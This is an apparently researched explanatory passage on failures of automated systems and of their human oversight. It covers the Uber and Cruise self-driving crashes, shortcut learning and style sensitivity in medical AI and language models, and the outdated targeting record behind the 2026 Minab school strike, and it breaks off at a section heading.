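The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her category, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, and it couldn't calculate a direction from a single position. Whenever a category lasted long enough to give her a short track, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car, although she was walking across the road the whole time. The goal it assumed for her seems to have outweighed the track.

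A person pushing a bicycle in the dark is hard to classify, and the NTSB accepts that a system under development will make such mistakes. But the classification should have mattered less, because something that has been moving towards the car's lane for four seconds will probably enter it, whether it's a pedestrian, a cyclist or an object. Uber also had good reason to expect people to cross there without a crosswalk. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

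Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. An emergency was any situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or required the deceleration to increase by more than 5 m/s² each second. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but the software didn't signal to her that it had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

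Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to perhaps 33. The braking force could build up only slowly and would not have reached its maximum before impact. If it could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been perhaps 23 mph. To avoid hitting Herzberg, the software needed to detect the danger sooner, which would have been much more likely if it had kept her tracking history.

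### One operator and three missing safeguards

Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB measured this operator's attention using video from a camera that faced her. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on an earlier lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

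Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the recording suggests. In a test there, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could make out a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet.

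The operator's attention mattered so much because Uber had removed or neglected three other safeguards. The first was a second operator in each car, who recorded unusual events on a laptop while the other watched the road. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

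The second was Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber's modifications switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The system was also designed to respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the speed of the car. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence when it re-created the crash on a closed track at the correct speed. The Volvo either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly before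 hitting it.

The third safeguard was a camera facing the operator, but Uber seldom reviewed its recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones; Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

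### Blame and the human supervisor

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

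Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that such operators serve as a "moral crumple zone". They take the legal and moral impact when the machine fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. People lose concentration when they watch a system that nearly always works, so they can't reliably give the constant attention that a company depends on. When they fail, the blame falls on them instead of the design. Htin would therefore make companies show that they gave the supervisor a realistic chance of doing the job.

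There is also a good case for holding the operator responsible. She had completed three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. Htin treats her watching a television show as an example of what happens when people monitor reliable machines, which seems too generous. Attention can drift unintentionally, but she put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive started. Companies would also find it harder to rely on careful operators if there were no consequences for watching television at the wheel.

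Her responsibility does not reduce Uber's. Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones, so it knew that some others were doing the same, yet it made a single operator the main protection in an emergency. The design would have failed a careful operator too, because it gave no warning during the one second that Uber had reserved for her to take over. The conviction may make other operators put their phones away, but it gives companies no reason to sound the alert earlier.

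### How Cruise's taxi misjudged the collision

Cruise's taxi had no operator on board. Contractors in Arizona could connect to it when needed, but nobody watched it continuously. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to work out what had gone wrong. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of a law firm Cruise also hired.

The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the taxi's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at almost 22 mph, threw her in front of the taxi and drove away. Nearly two seconds before that collision, the taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with one, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. It then lost track of her, detecting her only intermittently, and braked because something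 unidentified was in the way. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent found that the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

The software then had to either keep the taxi where it was or pull it out of traffic, depending on the kind of collision it had registered. It identified the kind of collision from tracking data from the moments before the impact. By then the woman was so close that the taxi's own body hid much of her from the lidar. The software registered a side impact, although she had hit the front bumper and gone under a front wheel. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found three errors behind the decision to keep driving: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her, and where the taxi itself was.

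The taxi came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body's resistance made the left front wheel spin, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The slipping wheel put the taxi into a fault mode, and it stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the fault, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The contractors in Arizona connected within 5 seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over.

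Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the taxi apparently did what its designers had specified, like the Airbus in Warsaw. Exponent also admitted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. This is a reason to distrust findings that favour Cruise, but the admission about human drivers went against the interests of the company paying for the work.

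Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted to get cars out of the way quickly because the company had faced public criticism when its taxis blocked traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, but driving off after running someone over can cripple or kill them, while a taxi that stays put unnecessarily blocks a lane until a remote operator has looked at the video. The software should therefore have required stronger evidence that the collision was harmless than a second or two of poor tracking data before it moved the car.

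### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's taxis had nobody on board to supervise them, so much of the human oversight took place after an incident, when regulators examined what had happened. They depended on Cruise for the evidence, much as the FAA had depended on Boeing's documents. Cruise's law firm wrote a report on the company's dealings with regulators, which Cruise filed with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

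On the night of the crash, Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting news stories that left out the Nissan. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in an internal chat that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials later that day. At those briefings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed nine camera views at once, one of which showed the dragging. They had decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

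Cruise discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments on the same day, but left it out of its first two written reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It also showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact and did not correct its public account after learning more.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. It suspended the permit on 24 October. Cruise kept its fleet running until then, presumably with taxis that would have pulled over in the same way after a similar collision. The DMV saw the full video at a meeting on 13 October, so Cruise's silence explains at most about the first ten days of the delay. But if the DMV had known on 3 October what Cruise knew,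 it could have asked that day whether the other taxis were safe.

The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead them, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any of the regulators. Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for breaching their trust, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding about intent.

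### Changes after the crashes

Uber corrected the faults in its software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor.

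Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through its new software and reported that the software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose causes it already knew. Uber also said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. By then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, which is weak evidence for a road where cars travel at 45 mph.

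Arizona had not required companies to apply for permission before testing driverless cars. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application explaining how the company would deal with inattentive operators. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate developers' safety reports and make them mandatory rather than voluntary.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change their software so that the cars would stay still after a similar collision. Koopman wants a more general rule that a car may not move after a crash until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He also thinks remote operators should call the emergency services as soon as they suspect an injury. There is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did so in San Francisco, where a bystander made the call.

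Staying still is not always safe either. When the taxi stopped, one of its tyres was resting on the woman's leg. Rescuers used the taxi's communication link to ask the contractors in Arizona to keep it in place while they freed her. In another crash, rescuers might need the car to move, and someone would have to be able to hear the request and act on it.

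## Medical AI that responds to irrelevant details

Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, so they could find and change it after the crash. Much medical AI has no such written rule because it learns from past cases. Some details that affect its answers have nothing to do with the illness, such as which hospital took an X-ray or an extra space in a patient's message. Others are very important, but the model gives them the wrong weight.

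### How a model learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels on the training examples as often as possible. This procedure doesn't distinguish signs of disease from coincidences, so any detail that improves the match gains influence over the classifier's answers, whether or not a doctor would consider it relevant.

Suppose a skin clinic trains a classifier on 500 photographs of melanomas and 500 of harmless moles. Its surgeons draw on the skin around moles they intend to remove, so ink appears in 400 of the melanoma photographs and 50 of the others. A classifier that answered "melanoma" only when it detected ink would be right about 850 of the 1,000 photographs (400 melanomas and 450 harmless moles). If the clinic tested it on new photographs of its own patients, it would still be right about 85% of the time, because the surgeons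 would have marked the same kinds of moles. At a clinic that used no ink, it would miss every melanoma.

Real classifiers combine shortcuts with genuine signs of disease, which makes the shortcuts harder to find. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that surgical ink next to harmless moles led a classifier to rate several of them as more dangerous. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell significantly. Such errors would lead to unnecessary surgery. The citing paper's own photographs also contained surgical markings. Its researchers thought this mattered less because they had included no harmless moles, but they conceded that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often. If so, the ink could have helped their classifier too.

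### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

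They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. One classifier trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had these results:

| Basis for ranking the patients | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
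| Classifier | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Classifier | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Classifier | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Name of the hospital, ignoring the image | NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.861 |

Mount Sinai supplied 27% of the images in the combined collection but 91% of the pneumonia cases, so the hospital's name alone was a good guide to whether an image showed pneumonia. The name can't help rank patients within one hospital, where the pneumonia classifier did much worse. Another classifier, trained to recognise the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), an earlier version of the study, mentions that the metal markers showing left and right on an X-ray often differed between hospitals, which made them one easy clue to where an image came from.

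The table does not prove that the classifier used this clue, so Zech's team tested it with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the classifier performed consistently in Indiana. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better on new images from the same two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the problem.

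The size of the loss is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the AUC there could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Classifiers trained at one of the other hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. But training and using a model at a single hospital does not guarantee protection. If one scanner serves intensive care and another serves outpatients, the type of scanner would be as useful a clue as the hospital's name.

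### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the link between asthma and a lower risk of death from pneumonia was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. The model's inputs included asthma but not intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model's rule to decide admissions would have sent home patients with asthma, whose death rate was low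 because they were admitted.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which are much harder to interpret. On one set of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they knew several ways to correct how a neural network handled asthma, they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home.

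Twenty years later, Caruana's team returned to the data of 14,199 of these patients with a model that was both readable and accurate. It uses 46 inputs and adds up a separate score for each, plus scores for ten pairs of inputs:

risk score = constant + score for age + score for asthma + … + scores for pairs

The model converts the total of its scores into a probability of death. Doctors can view each score as a graph, and the graph for asthma wrongly showed it lowering the risk of death. They can delete or redraw that graph without changing the rest of the model. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, so being readable did not make it less accurate here.

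The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients received earlier or more intensive treatment. They showed a recorded heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. However, experts can only catch patterns that surprise them. They noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and a false pattern that matched their expectations would probably have stayed in the model.

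Asthma also differs from surgical ink because it is medically important. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the uncorrected model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients die under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

### Spelling, spacing and tone in patients' messages

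Large language models work from the patient's own words, which contain many details besides the symptoms. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Medium is the Message* whether the style of a message affects the medical advice the models give. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions where the patient's sex matters.

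The researchers made nine altered versions of each message. Some swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ("wow", "really"). Others added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in capitals or lower case. Four models answered the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. From each answer, the researchers recorded whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or have a test or referral.

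Language models can give different answers to the same message, so some advice would have changed anyway. The researchers therefore measured how often a model's advice changed when it received the original message again, and subtracted this from the changes after an alteration. The remainder, in percentage points, was as follows for advice about managing at home:

| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
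|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Advice about visits and tests changed less, by about 3 points on average. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9% increase in recommendations to manage at home, but the paper's figure of about 7 includes changes in both directions. The shift towards managing at home averaged 4.6 points. Women fared worse than men in several comparisons. For instance, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients after the researchers added extra spaces.

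A smaller Llama model rewrote the messages for tone and gender, and it may have altered some medical facts. The researchers inserted the extra spaces with a simple text replacement, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The results for the extra spaces are the best evidence in the study, because extra spaces give a doctor no reason to change the advice.

The researchers also gave the models 1,333 cases based on medical exams and asked for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by about 7 points after the alterations. It fell by 7.6 points in long conversations and by 7.5 when the models read the case, which offers little support for the researchers' conclusion that the problem grows when a model converses with a patient. The larger effect seems to come from the different task or cases.

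### How doctors respond to the same changes

Clinicians supplied the correct answers for that study but did not read the altered messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students, using 800 texts. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. Changes in gender and style affected the models' advice more than the students'.

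The result was the opposite when an AI system had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' average advice barely changed. The students weren't necessarily wrong, because the summaries may have omitted or played down symptoms. In that case, the students were responding to a real difference that the models missed.

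*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next study, compared five models with ten physicians who had practised for 12 years on average. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the patient wrote in a colourful tone, accuracy fell by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model.

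Rewriting a case might have changed something medically relevant, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of alteration, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. The doctors gained 0.8, but their stability means little because the researchers had selected the cases for it. The models' losses are more informative because most doctors saw no reason to change their advice on these cases.

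These models tended to recommend too much care, and the alterations made this tendency stronger. In the 2025 study, the alterations had moved advice towards too little care. Style therefore changes the advice, but the direction varies. None of the five models was among the strongest available by September 2026, so the size of the effect may also differ in newer models.

### Why average accuracy hides changed advice

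Suppose a model advises 100 patients on whether to see a doctor and is right for 90 of them. The same patients then send the same information with a few typing errors:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is 90% both times, yet 10 patients get different advice. Accuracy depends on the difference between the two kinds of change, and inconsistency depends on their sum:

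change in accuracy = (5 − 5) ÷ 100 = 0%

patients with different advice = (5 + 5) ÷ 100 = 10%

Some changes may also matter more than others. If the five new errors tell people with serious illnesses to stay at home, and the five corrections spare healthy people a visit, the model has become more dangerous even though its accuracy is the same. Gourabathina and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2025 study's patient messages, with no change in overall accuracy but significantly more cases in which a model wrongly reduced a patient's care.

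Newer models can show the same pattern. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers six leading models that had to judge how urgently patients needed care. The researchers varied the wording of the cases and whether the models had to choose a letter or could answer freely:

| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable answers | Emergencies rated too low |
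|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the original wording, free answers reduced the overall score by about one point but more than doubled the underestimated emergencies. The set contained only four emergency entries, so these figures are rough. Patients' language led to more underestimates when the message contained only symptoms and more overestimates when it also gave measurements.

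Free-form answers might explain part of the disagreement between the 2025 and 2026 studies. In the 2025 study, the models wrote free-form answers to patients, and another model extracted the advice. The 2026 study measured three yes-or-no decisions.

A doctor who reviews the model's advice one patient at a time sees only one version of each message, so the doctor can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice without the typing errors. The advice may look reasonable. The doctor can still catch a wrong answer by judging the case independently, but finding out that spelling caused it requires running the model on a corrected version of the message.

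### Details that should change the answer

A small detail can also be decisive. A penicillin allergy may take up one line in a long record, and a model that ignores that line and recommends penicillin is dangerous. Stable answers are therefore not enough to show that a model is safe. A program that told everyone to see a doctor would pass every test that varied the spelling or tone of the input, but it would give the same answer to a person with a heart attack and a person with a cold.

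Some tests change one important fact and check whether the answer changes with it. *MedEinst* (2026), for example, contains pairs of cases with identical symptoms, where a previous collapsed lung in the patient's history becomes a previous blood clot in a deep vein. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, did this for drug warnings that depend on facts such as age, pregnancy or kidney function. They tested 28 models on 284 questions about fixed cases and 183 in which a changed fact switched a warning on or off. Average accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones:

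| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Warning applies | Warning no longer applies | Both cases in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 28 models, yet it answered both questions correctly in fewer than half of the pairs. That is about the rate expected if its two answers were unrelated (0.699 × 0.699 ≈ 0.49). A model that reliably applied the rules it knew would more often get both right or both wrong. The scoring was strict, since a model had to select exactly the right set of options.

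Many models kept a warning after the reason for it no longer applied, sometimes even though their explanation mentioned the new fact. Keeping an unnecessary warning is usually safer than omitting a needed one, but it can deny a patient a useful drug. It would also create more needless alerts, like those that led staff at UCSF to dismiss an overdose warning.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used 150 medical exam questions to test whether six models could ignore irrelevant details and identify decisive ones. Adding a sentence with the patient's age, sex and race changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. They also asked each model to make a small, realistic change to a case so that a different answer became correct. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. In one successful attempt, the model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of heparin,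 a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

Neither figure is very reliable. The added sentence often gave the patient's age as 45, even before a question about a newborn, so it wasn't always irrelevant. For the new answer, the researchers took the first option that differed from the model's own, and a small change may not have been enough to make some of those options correct. AI models judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked them.

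MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, shows why the two abilities need separate tests. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points after an alteration, but it started with the lowest accuracy of the five models. In the drug test, it recognised more of the necessary warnings than any other model, yet it correctly handled only 32.4% of the cases where a warning no longer applied. Some of its stability may come from a tendency to give the same answer whatever the message contains. In *Beyond Accuracy*, however, it was the most accurate and stable of six models, and the best at finding a decisive change.

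Deciding which details are irrelevant can be difficult. A patient who says they are "maybe" feverish gives weaker evidence than one who has taken their temperature, so an uncertain tone can be a good reason to give different advice. Sudden spelling mistakes could be a symptom of a stroke. How confidently someone else states an opinion is a weaker reason to change the advice, but *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a message presented an outside opinion assertively. Developers can ask doctors to settle doubtful cases, though the doctors will not always agree. The medical students in the MedPerturb study agreed only moderately on what the patients should do, even when they read the same text.

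## The strike on the school in Minab and an outdated database record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. At least 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility about ten years after a wall had separated the school from the base. Like a penicillin allergy in a patient's record, the entry was a single detail that should influence the outcome, but it was out of date.

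Satellite images, videos, missile fragments and the school's website are public, but the Pentagon has apparently not published its inquiry. Most of what has emerged about how the US military approved the target comes from anonymous officials who spoke to news organisations, mainly Bloomberg and CNN.

### What the public evidence shows

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base share one compound, according to Straight Arrow News. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), suggests that builders had finished the walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had also been easy to find online for years, according to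 The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

The compound next door still belonged to the IRGC. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it included a pharmacy, a gym, a sports field, and living quarters for a military unit about 165 yards from the school. Blasts damaged at least five buildings there. The site the US attacked was therefore at least partly military, and the school was part of that site in US records.

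Weapons analysts identified fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have Tomahawks but did not explain how it could have obtained them.

Counts of the dead range from 150 to 182, and some reports say "nearly 200". The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, and Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. But in a background note, Amnesty International (2026) reports that the Iranian authorities gave 168 as the number of *people*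 killed, so the higher toll may come from mistaking the total for the number of children. On 3 March, the news agency of Iran's judiciary had listed 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents, 150 in total. The most likely toll seems to be 155 to 170 dead, about 120 of them children.

### MIDB, MARS and Maven

The outdated entry was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. Bloomberg reviewed the Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, and its findings appear in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. Under the doctrine, MIDB is the authoritative source for all target lists and for the no-strike lists, which name places that US forces must not attack. One wrong entry can therefore cause errors in both kinds of list. If MIDB lists a school as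 a naval facility, planners can propose it as a target, and presumably nobody will have put it on the no-strike list.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, warned in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". The Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is replacing MIDB, automates more of the updating. It is years behind schedule, so the military uses both systems.

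Staff work with this information in the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 data sources and helps users choose targets, plan strikes and direct operations. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Using one system can close gaps between systems, but more reviewers then see the same information, including any errors in it.

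### Seven years without a correction

The table separates the parts of the timeline that outsiders can check from those that depend on anonymous accounts:

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base share a compound | Satellite images |
| 2016 to 2017 | Wall and separate entrance appear | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Playground markings and painted walls are visible | Satellite images |
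| 2019 | Analyst notes the changes in a separate tool | Anonymous sources, Bloomberg |
| After 2019 | Several more reviews leave the database unchanged | Anonymous sources, Bloomberg |
| Before the strike | Commanders set aside warnings about old data | Anonymous sources, CNN |
| 28 February 2026, about 10:45 | Missiles hit the school | Images and video; time from the provincial governor |

While examining possible future targets in Iran, the analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no connection to MIDB, the targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders. According to Bloomberg, at least two systems for recording remarks on imagery lacked this connection.

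The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the imagery did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline, because an image from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall, the entrance and the playground were added. The military's image may have been less clear than the commercial ones, or reviewers may have seen the wall and not considered it important. If they did see it, a newer photograph might not have helped unless someone had also asked whether the building was still military.

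Keeping such records current is slow. From 2017, US intelligence staff updated several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the most important ones alone took more than a year. According to CNN's sources, before the war with Iran analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. This order makes sense for missile launchers, which may have moved, but it leaves records out of date for buildings whose use has changed.

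### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Staff had only days to assess and approve the opening targets because talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in earlier conflicts, but that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

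Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders had approved strikes despite warnings about old data. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of CNN's report, the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and called for someone to verify the information again. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency".

Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so these alerts may have appeared on a large share of the records. A commander could not have told from the alert alone which records were wrong. The doctors at UCSF had a similar problem with their thousands of alerts, but a doctor with a sick patient has less choice about when to act. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer quoted by NDTV, said of the strike that haste is easier to understand when forces respond to an attack than when they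 hit pre-planned targets in a war their own side chose to start.

Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this, or why they would have relied on Maven if, as in CNN's account, another part of the process was already displaying warnings. Perhaps the database's alerts did not appear in Maven, or the commanders who saw them were not the people who relied on Maven. Connecting the systems would solve the first problem but not the second, in which the right people saw the warnings and went ahead anyway.

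### Two reviews that could have questioned the record

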